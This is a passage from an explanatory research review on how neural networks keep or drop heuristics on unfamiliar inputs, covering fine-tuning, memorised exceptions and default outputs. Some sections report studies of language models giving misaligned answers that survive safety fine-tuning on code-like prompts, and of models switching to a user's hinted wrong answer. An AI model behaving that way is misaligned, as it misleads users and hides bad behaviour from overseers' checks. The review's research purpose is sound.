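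If the circuit is vestigial, the first symbol must once have governed the network's answers to familiar strings. The phases during training are weaker evidence of this than they first appear. Li and colleagues charted only the points at which a network's accuracy on familiar strings was at least 99%. A network that accurate can't be following FIRST-SYMBOL alone on those strings, for the same reason that the finished networks can't. The chart therefore shows that networks judged novel strings by their first symbol for a while and later stopped, but not that they ever judged familiar strings that way.

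The additive sum could also produce these phases. Li and colleagues report that networks tended to label the novel strings False at the start of training, probably because the False training strings are much more varied than the True ones. Suppose $b$ starts far below zero and gradually rises while $a$ stays at 2. Suppose also that $c$ is large enough to keep the score of every string with unequal counts below zero. At first, the network labels all strings with equal counts False. When $b$ passes −2, the network labels those that start with an opening bracket True, which gives a score of about 55% on the novel set. When $b$ passes zero, the network labels all of them True, and the score falls to 0%. If training stopped in the middle stage, the network would look like a FIRST-SYMBOL network, even though no circuit had replaced another.

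### Competing rules during training

According to the leftover hypothesis, models learn the heuristic first and the better rule later. In other experiments, models have switched back and forth between the two on novel inputs. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied two tasks, turning statements into questions, which Li and colleagues later used, and changing past-tense verbs to the present. In the second task, "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" should become "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will write "smile".

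Qin and colleagues trained 50 models on each mixture of data, varying only the random seed. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable, but in some runs accuracy on novel sentences kept swinging. They measured this by saving each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in novel accuracy between consecutive saves. A run that alternated between 20% and 80% would score 0.6, and a run that had settled would score close to zero. On the question task, every run that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on novel sentences, which means the model was consistently applying either the hierarchical rule or the linear one.

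The training data affected which rule the models learned. The models were also trained to copy statements, some of which had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Models that never saw such statements all failed to learn the hierarchical rule, while models that copied only such statements strongly favoured it. Mixing in statements without a clause in the middle made more runs unstable, and the stable runs could end up with either rule.

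The variety of grammatical structures in the copied statements also mattered. When the statements had clauses in the middle but fewer than five distinct structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 structures, accuracy on novel inputs swung up and down. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

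Qin and colleagues describe the two rules as competing throughout training, and a heuristic that keeps coming and going isn't a leftover from an early stage. Accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't reveal the competition, because both rules give the same answers there. FIRST-SYMBOL, by contrast, is wrong on about a quarter of familiar strings, but the *combined* rule and EQUAL-COUNT are both always right on them. If the bracket networks use the combined rule, their case is similar, because two rules fit the training data equally well and only chance or weight decay determines which one a network ends up with.

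### Measurements that would separate the accounts

The most direct test is to measure how the first symbol affects the network's internal score on familiar False strings. Swapping the first bracket with a later one of the opposite kind changes the first symbol but keeps the counts the same. For example, swapping the first and last brackets of `(()(()` gives `)()(((`, and both are familiar False strings. If the network adds up evidence as in the table, the swap should lower the score on average over many such pairs. If the network fully suppresses the cue on familiar strings, the score should stay about the same.

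A clear drop would show that the cue is active on familiar strings but outweighed by the rest of the network. It wouldn't show where the cue came from, since a leftover circuit could be outweighed too. A result with no drop would be harder to interpret. The network might check the counts first and use the first symbol only if they were equal. It would then follow the combined rule, but the first symbol would have no effect on False strings. The string of twenty opening brackets described earlier would help in that case, because a network that follows the combined rule should answer False to it even if it checks the counts first.

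To find out whether the heuristic ever decided the network's answers on familiar strings, researchers would need to examine networks before they reach 99% accuracy. If it did, there should be a period when accuracy on familiar strings is around 75% and most mistakes are on False strings that begin with an opening bracket. If there is no such period and early mistakes depend on the counts instead, the circuit was probably never useful in the way the leftover hypothesis requires.

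Li and colleagues released their data, their code and the weights of all 270 networks at five points in training, so anyone could run the swap test and the test with twenty opening brackets on the existing networks. Looking for an early FIRST-SYMBOL period probably requires new training runs with more frequent saves, but networks this small take little compute to train.

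## Does later training remove a heuristic or only suppress it on familiar inputs?

According to the leftover hypothesis, training can switch a circuit off for the inputs it covers while the circuit keeps working on others. Researchers can look for this in models trained first on a large body of general data (*pretraining*) and then, more briefly, on narrower data (*fine-tuning*). If a model learns a heuristic in pretraining that it doesn't need in fine-tuning, they can check whether the heuristic is still there afterwards, and it often is. But fine-tuning also tends to change behaviour on inputs quite unlike its own data, which we wouldn't expect if training suppressed heuristics only on familiar inputs.

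### A cue that the later data never contain

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained image classifiers on small photographs of ten kinds of object. In 60% of the photographs they drew a tiny box whose position revealed the correct label, and the classifiers came to rely on it. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers on 2,500 photographs without boxes. They also tried their own method, designed to break this reliance.

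| Test pictures | After ordinary fine-tuning (small step size) | After the targeted method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the object | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, photograph replaced by a random one | 90.1% | 8.75% |

In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a lower score is better. Guessing would score about 10%.

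The fine-tuned networks recognise objects in photographs like those in the second round, scoring 75.8%. But when a box appears, they follow it about nine times in ten, even when the photograph shows something else. A test that used only photographs like those in the second round would not reveal this.

*LEVI* (2024) gives a simple mathematical reason why such a cue survives. In a cut-down version, suppose a model computes $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for the box and $x_2$ for the object. With squared error and step size $\eta$, each training example changes the weight on the box as follows:

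$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 - \eta(\hat{y} - y)x_1$$

If no later photograph has a box, $x_1$ is always zero and so is the correction to $w_1$, so fine-tuning leaves $w_1$ unchanged, however long it lasts. Weight decay would shrink $w_1$, but very little over a short round of small steps.

The outcome changes if the later photographs contain boxes in random positions. If $x_1$ averages zero and is independent of the object and the label, the average correction to $w_1$ is $-\eta w_1 \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]$, which gradually shrinks $w_1$ to zero. In this model, later training can remove the heuristic when the cue is present but useless, but not when the cue is absent. A deep network might instead learn to cancel the cue's effect without losing the heuristic.

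The result only loosely resembles the bracket case. The networks had seen many boxed pictures in their first round of training, so such pictures are novel only relative to the second round. Fine-tuning also did not teach the networks to suppress the box, because the fine-tuning pictures had no boxes. In the bracket task, by contrast, every training string had a first symbol, and only certain combinations of symbols were missing.

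Lubana and colleagues found ways to remove the networks' reliance on the box. Fine-tuning with a large step size made the networks ignore it, but the researchers warn that this probably also distorts much of what the first round taught. Their targeted method trains on pictures with and without boxes. It penalises differences between the network's average internal responses to the two kinds, and pushes the weights far enough from the old ones that a network with weights halfway between the old and new would do badly. Networks that had seen a box in *every* first-round picture also changed how they classified pictures under ordinary fine-tuning. They had never learned to recognise the objects, so they had to learn something new to do the new task.

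### A thin change over an older skill

An older mechanism can also survive later training when a network's answers suggest that it is gone. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, pretrained small transformers to count how often a letter, named in an instruction at the start, occurs in a string. In one setting, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for *a* and 0.1% for *b*. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*, often using strings that had exactly one more *b* than *a*.

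When a string has one more *b* than *a*, a network can find the number of *b*s by counting the *a*s and adding one. This correctly gives 3 for `aabbb`, but it gives 2 for `abbb`, which has three *b*s. Networks from the 99.9% setting did well on strings with the pattern and poorly on strings without it, as we would expect if they had learned this method.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper" around the old skill, and they tested for it by deleting neurons. After fine-tuning with a small step size, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the network's ability to count *a* and made it worse at the new task. They could also read the count of *a* off the network's internal values with a simple linear formula, which is weaker evidence on its own but consistent with the deletion results.

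They also retrained the fine-tuned networks to count *a*. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on *b*, networks that had been trained extensively on counting both letters in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the 99.9% setting, where the wrapper evidence is strongest, recovery took about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had started out counting *b* needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size. The old skill therefore came back faster than a new one would have formed, but in the 99.9% setting it took only about a third fewer steps.

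A test with more natural text gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues trained language models to write short children's stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, a classifier found twists in 12% of the stories, the same rate as for a control model never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists, and after 30 steps the rate was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. Other versions of the fine-tuning were less effective even before this retraining, and one left twists in 44% of the stories.

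Step size mattered throughout, and the networks kept more of the old skill when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining step size than when it used a tenth. The finding that fine-tuning only adds a wrapper is therefore limited to fine-tuning with small steps, which is common.

This is good evidence that an old mechanism can outlast the behaviour it used to produce. It doesn't show that the mechanism controls the output on novel inputs, and one result is evidence against that. In the 99.9% setting, the fine-tuned networks quickly became worse at counting *a* when instructed to, although no fine-tuning example gave that instruction. The suppression therefore extended beyond the fine-tuning data, and the researchers had to delete neurons or train the network again to undo it. The networks also seem to have applied the rule "count *a* and add one" to strings with and without the pattern,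 which would make it ordinary shortcut learning rather than a heuristic used only on out-of-distribution inputs.

Editing weights can also remove a shortcut that fine-tuning itself introduced. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) examines the update $\Delta W$, meaning the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. Any such matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

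with the strengths $\sigma_i$ in descending order. Dropping the weakest parts reduced reliance on the shortcut while mostly keeping accuracy on the task. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the gap due to the shortcut shrank by up to five times and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The effect was more modest on the other datasets. The method needs no further training, but it depends on the shortcut and the real task occupying different parts of the update. If fine-tuning taught the model nothing except the shortcut, there would be nothing to separate.

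### Behaviour that survives on one kind of prompt

In some large language models, emergent misalignment survives later training only on inputs that don't resemble the latest training data. Emergent misalignment is a general tendency to give harmful or deceptive answers, so it is much broader than a heuristic. It can appear after developers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

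Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After training on all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard test questions. When they asked the same questions with an instruction that made the prompt look like a coding task, the rate was about ten times higher. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

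The misalignment rate on code-like prompts was ten times the rate on ordinary prompts, but it was still only 0.41%. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question from each of three models, and about ten of the 2,400 answers were misaligned, concentrated in two of the eight questions. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results for GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone, where 20% of answers were misaligned on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked coding. If those rates are comparable, the chat examples eliminated over 99% of the misbehaviour on code-like prompts too, though the chat data looked nothing like code. The remaining difference between prompt types is evidence of suppression that depends on the input, but most of the later training's effect carried over to code-like prompts.

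The contrast was much larger when the researchers put both kinds of example into a single round of fine-tuning. With 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the code-like prompts. On ordinary prompts the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But this experiment had no later round of training that could suppress the bad behaviour. The model learned to behave well in chat and badly in code at the same time.

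Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad examples shifts the model's behaviour in general and also ties the bad behaviour to features of the examples, such as a code format. Later training on harmless chat could then reverse the general shift without fully erasing the tie. They tested this hypothesis about the model's internals only by looking at the model's answers.

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also differs from the one in the bracket task. Code-like prompts resemble data from an earlier round of GPT-4o's training and are unfamiliar only relative to the last round. The GPT-4o result therefore shows old behaviour persisting on inputs similar to the data it was learned from, while in the bracket task a rule determines the output on inputs for which training never provided an answer.

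Earlier training can also persist when developers want it to. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks by taking actions, not just by answering questions. The results suggested that the model developers' safety training might not carry over to such tasks. But when the researchers did their own safety training, the safety gains survived later training for helpfulness. They suspect this is because safe and helpful behaviour overlap in these tasks, so training for helpfulness would do little to undo the safety training.

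### Circuits before and after post-training

A model's answers alone can't show whether training removed a mechanism or whether other mechanisms now outweigh it, so several papers from 2026 compare language models' components before and after further training. Much of this work concerns *post-training*, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

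In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues trained a single three-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. Before and after training, they looked for the circuit of attention heads that mattered to its answers. After fine-tuning on example answers, 59.0% of the heads in the original circuit were still in the circuit, compared with 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Elsewhere they report overlaps of about 52% and 68%.

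Much of this overlap could arise by chance, because each circuit contains about half of the model's heads. A random set of heads the same size as the fine-tuned circuit would include about 46% of the original circuit's heads, and one the same size as the circuit after reinforcement learning would include about 51%. The overlap is clearly above chance after reinforcement learning but only slightly above it after ordinary fine-tuning. Low overlap doesn't prove that training destroyed the old mechanism, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different-looking circuits can share a mechanism.

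Another possibility is that post-training keeps a circuit but changes how strongly its parts act. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-4B in tasks where the model learns labels from examples in its prompt. The researchers found 189 relevant attention heads in the pretrained model and examined the same heads in the assistant version. Post-training had not rewired the heads that read the labels, but it had strengthened other, inhibitory heads. A network could suppress a heuristic through this kind of inhibition, but that would support the leftover hypothesis only if the inhibition acted on familiar inputs and failed on novel ones.

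In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study the case closest to a heuristic. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B". Models often switched from the correct answer to the hinted one. In three of the five models examined, eight attention heads accounted for most of these switches. Resetting those heads to their values without the hint returned 69% to 92% of the switched answers to the correct option, compared with at most 8% when resetting eight random heads.

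The heads involved in following hints already had that role before post-training. When Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained weights for some of these heads into the assistant model, it followed hints about as often as before. They also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. So a small amount of unrelated training can make a model apply an existing heuristic to a new kind of prompt.

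A final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the heuristic. When researchers compared models before and after this stage, the effect of hints had grown in 12 of 13 tests. In two pairs of models, they also made each model use the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. This moved the effect of a suggested answer 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level, which suggests the final stage had mainly changed how the model used mechanisms it already had.

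Whether post-training as a whole increases hint-following depends on the prompt format. It seems to in chat format, but four of the six pretrained models could barely answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both versions of each model can read, post-training significantly reduced hint-following in four of the six model families. It increased hint-following in one family, but the increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the text the model wrote. Assistant training doesn't use the plain-text format, so the reduction again extended to inputs unlike the later training data. However, the assistant models still follow hints in chat, their most familiar format, so this heuristic isn't confined to novel inputs.

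## Can a model memorise the exceptions to a heuristic and apply it to everything new?

A model can rely on a heuristic that is wrong about some training examples and still get every one right by memorising the exceptions. It can't have memorised a new exception, so it falls back on the heuristic. Image classifiers do this to some extent, though they rarely use the heuristic alone.

### How a heuristic survives its exceptions

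Suppose a second farm supplies 1,000 training photographs. In 950 of them, cows stand on grass and other animals stand on straw. The other 50 are exceptions, such as a cow on straw or a goat on grass.

Relying on grass is the quickest way for the classifier to reduce its training loss, since it gives the right answer 950 times. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 50 exceptions. The classifier can reduce it by learning the animals' shapes, or by memorising details that occur in only one photograph, such as a smudge on the lens above a particular goat. If it memorises enough of these details, the loss falls to nearly zero, so further training does little to reduce the weight on grass. A new photograph of a goat on grass doesn't have the smudge, so the classifier labels the goat a cow.

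Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, observed that both people and small networks learned in this order, the rule first and the exceptions later. They sorted eight drawings of bugs, and a single feature gave the right answer for six and the wrong answer for two. In all 63 networks that saw both kinds of bug throughout training, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance early on, as it would if the network had adopted the rule. The final test used the same eight bugs, so it gives no evidence about new ones.

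### The fewest examples to memorise

Learning the animals' shapes would also lower the training loss, so we need to explain why a model would learn to use grass and smudges instead. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed that training favours the solution that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. They divide each input into a *core feature*, which reflects the true label (the animal's shape, in the farm example), a *spurious feature*, which reflects the cue (the background), and *noise features*, which vary at random and so can identify individual examples (the smudges).

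The core feature may be hard to read. Suppose the background is always clear, but the shape points to the wrong answer in 16% of photographs because the animal is half hidden or facing away. (This is the error rate if the shape feature equals the right answer, +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.) We can then compare a classifier that uses only the background with one that uses only the shape, where each memorises the photographs its feature gets wrong.

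| | Uses only the background | Uses only the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs left to memorise | 50 | about 160 |
| Errors on new typical photographs | 0% | 16% |
| Errors on new exceptions | 100% | 16% |
| Errors on new photographs in the original mix | 5% | 16% |

Both classifiers label all the training photographs correctly, but the first has to memorise far fewer of them. It also does better on held-out photographs from the same farm. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose it, even though it gets every new exception wrong.

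Memorising matters because it takes weight. Write the classifier's score as

$$w_{\text{core}}x_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{spu}}x_{\text{spu}} + w_{\text{noise}}\cdot x_{\text{noise}}$$

and suppose that every training photograph needs a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. With enough noise features, the noise in one photograph is almost unrelated to the noise in any other. Adding a multiple of one photograph's noise to $w_{\text{noise}}$ therefore changes that photograph's score and hardly affects the rest, which is what it means to memorise a photograph in this model.

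Let $s^2$ be the squared length of each photograph's noise. If the classifier puts a weight of 1 on the background, each exception starts with a score of 1 on the wrong side, and the noise features have to contribute 2 in the other direction. This adds $4/s^2$ to the sum of squared weights for each exception, or $200/s^2$ for all 50. If the classifier puts a weight of 1 on the shape instead, about half of the 1,000 photographs fall short of the required score by varying amounts. Making up these shortfalls adds about $500/s^2$.

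Sagawa and colleagues study logistic regression, a simple model of this form. If it has enough noise features, long training leads to the smallest weights that fit every example, so it would favour the background over the shape. They prove that the size of the weights needed for memorising depends on the number of exceptions if the model uses only the spurious feature, and on the number of *all* training examples if it uses only the core feature. Their proof also covers models that mix the two features, but it assumes an extreme case in which at most one training example in about 2,000 is an exception. The model then gets at least two thirds of the new examples in its worst group wrong.

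Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among women in this collection, so blond men are the exceptions. They gave the rarer groups extra weight during training. The smallest network couldn't fit all the training photographs and got 25.6% of new photographs wrong in its worst group. The largest networks fitted every training photograph but got more than 60% of new photographs wrong in their worst groups.

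Large networks did much better when the researchers threw away most of the typical photographs to make all groups the same size. A large network trained on only 3.4% of the data got 15.1% wrong in its worst group. The farm example shows why this should help. With 50 typical photographs and 50 exceptions, a classifier that uses only the background still has to memorise 50 photographs, but one that uses only the shape has to memorise about 16.

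Balanced data would help under almost any explanation, because the cue no longer predicts the label. Counting the exceptions more heavily in training also balances the groups, but it didn't solve the problem in the large networks, and this is better evidence for the hypothesis. In the logistic model, the smallest weights that fit every example are the same however heavily each example is counted.

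### Why this can't explain the bracket networks

The new exceptions in the table come from the same farm as the training photographs, so they are familiar inputs, as defined earlier. A model that memorises exceptions is wrong about as often as its heuristic on familiar inputs it was not trained on. A bracket network that combined FIRST-SYMBOL with memorised exceptions would therefore score about 75% on held-out strings, but all the bracket networks scored 99% or more.

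This is ordinary shortcut learning, except that the model doesn't apply the heuristic to the particular examples it trained on. Training accuracy therefore doesn't show the problem, but a developer can detect it by scoring held-out exceptions separately.

### When there is nothing to memorise with

If memorising exceptions lets a model keep the heuristic, a model that can't memorise should eventually stop using it. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. The cue matched the label in 90% of training examples and in half of the test examples. The core feature was fully reliable but weaker than the cue, so the model learned it more slowly.

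In the first case, the inputs had no details specific to individual examples. The model learned the cue first and got the majority right. It could reduce the remaining loss only by shifting weight to the core feature, and it ended up classifying new exceptions correctly. In the second case, the inputs also had random features that differed from one example to the next. The model again learned the cue first, but then used the random features to fit the exceptions. Its training loss reached zero, but it got new exceptions wrong.

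Bayat and colleagues prove that as a linear model's training data grows, its accuracy on new inputs approaches 100% if there are no example-specific features. If there are enough of these features and the cue is strong enough, the model's answers to new inputs instead come to match the cue almost always, whatever the true label.

On the second farm, the model relies on the background rather than the shape because the shape is often misleading. Here the core feature is perfectly reliable, but the model still relies on something else because the core feature is slow to learn. This case is more realistic, since real photographs nearly always contain details that identify them.

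Bayat and colleagues also propose a remedy, memorisation-aware training. They first train two networks on separate halves of the data, then have each one judge the examples that it didn't train on. An exception that a network would otherwise have memorised shows up here as a mistake. The researchers then train the main model with these held-out judgements added to its scores:

$$\text{loss} = \ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x) + \log \bar{p}(\cdot \mid x)),\, y\big)$$

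Here $f(x)$ is the main model's scores, one for each label, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The term $\bar{p}$ is the probability the held-out judgement gives each label, corrected for how often such judgements are right. Suppose $\bar{p}$ is 90% for "cow" when the photograph shows a goat on grass. The added term then favours "cow" by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, so the main model has to score "goat" above "cow" by more than that to classify the photograph correctly. For a cow on grass, the added term already favours the correct label, so the main model gains little by learning about grass.

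The usual measure of success is *worst-group accuracy*, meaning accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the model handles worst. When the researchers had no information about which examples were exceptions, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the bird, it rose from 66.4% to 88.1%. On CivilComments, it rose by less than one point.

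These gains don't show that memorisation caused the errors. An older method also uses two half-trained networks to guess which examples are exceptions, then concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. It did about as well on both image collections and better on the comments, so training more on exceptions may be enough to produce the gains.

### How much do real classifiers memorise?

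Each picture in the Waterbirds dataset shows a landbird or a waterbird against a background of land or water, which makes four groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared a network's accuracy on training pictures with its accuracy on test pictures for each group.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
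| Landbird on land (typical) | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on water (typical) | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water (exception) | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land (exception) | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Accuracy falls by about 12 percentage points between training and test pictures in both groups of exceptions, and by less than 1.5 points in the typical groups. We would expect the extra drop if the network had memorised some exceptions. But it misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even in training. Most of its errors on new exceptions therefore reflect a problem already present in training, where the network often follows the background despite having seen those pictures.

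One reason may be that You et al. kept the version of the network that did best on the worst group in a separate set of pictures, and that version may not have finished fitting the exceptions. The large networks that Sagawa et al. trained are a clearer case of memorised exceptions because they fitted every training example.

The network also didn't apply the heuristic to everything new. A classifier that used only the background would get no new exceptions right, while this one got 36% of one group and 57% of the other. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports higher figures for another network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, with 77.8% for landbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land. Both networks had first trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they probably started with some ability to recognise birds.

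Kumar also tried to pick out the memorised pictures by blurring them, reasoning that a memorised answer depends on details of one picture and so should change easily when they are blurred. Blurring changed the network's answer for about 70% of the training exceptions but for only 3.5% to 7.3% of the typical pictures. Retraining with more weight on the pictures whose answers had changed raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true groups instead gave 85.8%.

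This makes the blur test a promising way to find exceptions, though the result comes from a single run on one dataset. The result is weaker evidence that the network had memorised them. Blurring removes fine detail from the bird but leaves the background colour, so it would also change the answer of a network that had correctly recognised the bird from its beak or feet.

### Are the exceptions stored in a few neurons?

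You and colleagues then looked for the memorised exceptions inside their network. They set one, two or three neurons to zero, choosing those with the largest weights or those to which the loss was most sensitive. In this kind of network, they count each channel (a filter applied across the picture) as one neuron. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on exceptions but by no more than 2.2 points on typical pictures.

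If these neurons store particular training pictures, removing them should hurt accuracy more on exceptions from the training set than on new ones. For waterbirds on land, removing the three neurons with the largest weights changed training accuracy by 10.7 points and test accuracy by 0.3. For landbirds on water, however, it changed training accuracy by 1.6 points and test accuracy by 2.2. Most other comparisons went in the expected direction. The samples are small. Kumar counts 56 waterbirds on land in the training set, so a change of 10.7 points is six pictures.

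Even the clear result has another possible explanation. The memorised answers could be spread throughout the network but only just outweigh the background cue. Damage to any important neuron would then make the model get many exceptions wrong, while it would still get typical pictures right because the background and the bird agree. Removing equally large neurons that don't respond especially to exceptions would help to show which explanation is right.

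You and colleagues also trained the network further so that its internal responses would stay similar with and without the suspected neurons. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to an average of 80.9%. But starting ten epochs (passes through the training data) earlier brought almost no gain, and stopping the extra training after ten epochs instead of twenty left the network worse than before.

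### What happens when the memorising neurons are gone?

A stronger test is to build a network whose memorising neurons are known in advance. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) divided the neurons in one layer into two sets. Every training photograph used the first set, which made up 20% of the layer. Each photograph also used its own random selection of neurons from the second set, and those neurons could store details that helped with only that photograph. They could then test the trained network with and without the second set.

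On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on new photographs was about 45% with the neurons meant for memorising, similar to an ordinary network, and about 80% without them. The weights were the same in both tests, so these neurons must have caused many of the wrong answers.

This is more than the simple mechanism predicts. If the shared neurons had learned only the cue and the others had stored only the exceptions, removing the others would have left the model relying on the cue, and it would still have mislabelled new blond men. The shared neurons must have learned a good deal about hair colour, which the other neurons were overriding on new photographs.

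That fits a common view of shortcut learning. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe a remedy that retrains only a network's final layer on balanced data. The remedy assumes that the earlier layers have learned the core feature and that the final layer gives the spurious cue too much weight. If so, the core feature would still influence the output on new exceptions but wouldn't determine it.

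FairDropout's design may have encouraged the shared neurons to learn about hair colour, so Nanfack and Belilovsky's results on an ordinary network are also relevant. To find the neurons behind the network's answer to each training photograph, they removed neurons until that answer changed while the answers to other photographs stayed the same. Changing the answer took fewer removals for blond men than for other groups. Removing the neurons tied to a single blond man improved worst-group accuracy on new photographs in about 75% of cases. The memorising neurons in an ordinary network therefore seem to do some harm too.

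### When the exceptions are worth memorising

Developers sometimes want a model to memorise exceptions and apply a heuristic to everything new. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", so a language model should apply that rule to a verb it has never seen, but it also has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies when a single model can do both. In its setup, a fixed rule determines most of the training labels and the rest are random. The model has to reproduce the random labels for inputs it has seen and apply the rule to all other inputs.

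They find that a model needs spare capacity to memorise the random labels, and that penalising large weights can improve its answers to new inputs but make it forget some of those labels. Only some of the simple models they analyse can memorise the labels and answer new inputs as well as possible at the same time. In experiments with images, this conflict was much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own features.

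Nothing in such training data indicates whether a rule is sound or spurious. "Add -ed" and "grass means cow" both fit most of the examples, and a model can memorise the exceptions to either. But the "-ed" rule also works for most new verbs, whereas "grass means cow" fails when a cow is standing on straw.

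## What does a model answer when an input carries little it recognises?

The simplest heuristic ignores the input and always gives the same output. Image classifiers often drift towards such an output as their inputs become less familiar, and language models do something similar when asked about a subject they don't know. We can often predict this *default output* because it depends on the training answers and on how training penalises mistakes.

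### The best output that ignores the input

Suppose that 90% of a farm's training photographs show cows and 10% show goats. A classifier has to give the probability $p$ that a photograph shows a cow, but it can't use the photograph. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is zero where $0.9/p = 0.1/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$. The average loss there is about 0.33, compared with 0.69 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.47 for $p = 0.99$. So the classifier minimises its average loss by outputting a probability equal to the share of cows in the training data.

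Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the *optimal constant solution*, the single output with the lowest average training loss:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i)$$

When an input carries little that a model recognises, the model's answer depends on the loss it was trained with as well as the training labels. A model trained with cross-entropy gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. A model trained to predict a number using squared error gives the average of the training answers. A model that predicts both a number and a margin of uncertainty gives the same average, with a margin that matches the spread of all the training answers. That spread is usually much wider than the uncertainty about any one input.

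If the farm classifier gives "cow" a constant 90% probability and has to name one animal, it answers "cow" for every photograph. In the bracket task, both labels are equally common, so the optimal constant is 50%, which favours neither. A constant default can't explain the FIRST-SYMBOL networks, because their answers to novel strings vary with the first bracket.

### How outputs change as inputs become less familiar

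Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on altered or unusual versions of the same material. For example, networks trained on ImageNet photographs classified sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, and networks trained to estimate age from faces were tested on blurred faces. The networks learned three kinds of task, each with its own loss: predicting label probabilities (cross-entropy), predicting the reward for choosing each label (squared error), and predicting a number with its uncertainty.

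To measure how novel a test set was, the researchers trained a second, simple classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The novelty score is the average probability this classifier assigns to a test input being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. The researchers then measured the average distance between the main network's outputs and the optimal constant.

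The outputs moved closer to the constant as the novelty score rose, fairly consistently across the datasets and all three losses. Networks that predicted their own uncertainty gave larger values for it on novel inputs, as the optimal constant requires, so the networks weren't simply giving smaller numbers.

The novelty score is a rough measure. A test set of only black cows would score highly if black cows were a small part of the training data, though the classifier might have no trouble with them. The evidence is also weaker for text than for images. To make the Amazon test set more novel, the researchers kept only reviews that a model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the outputs closer to the constant.

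### Why the constant part of the network takes over

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal $\phi$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$, a set of numbers that stay the same for every input:

$$W\phi + b$$

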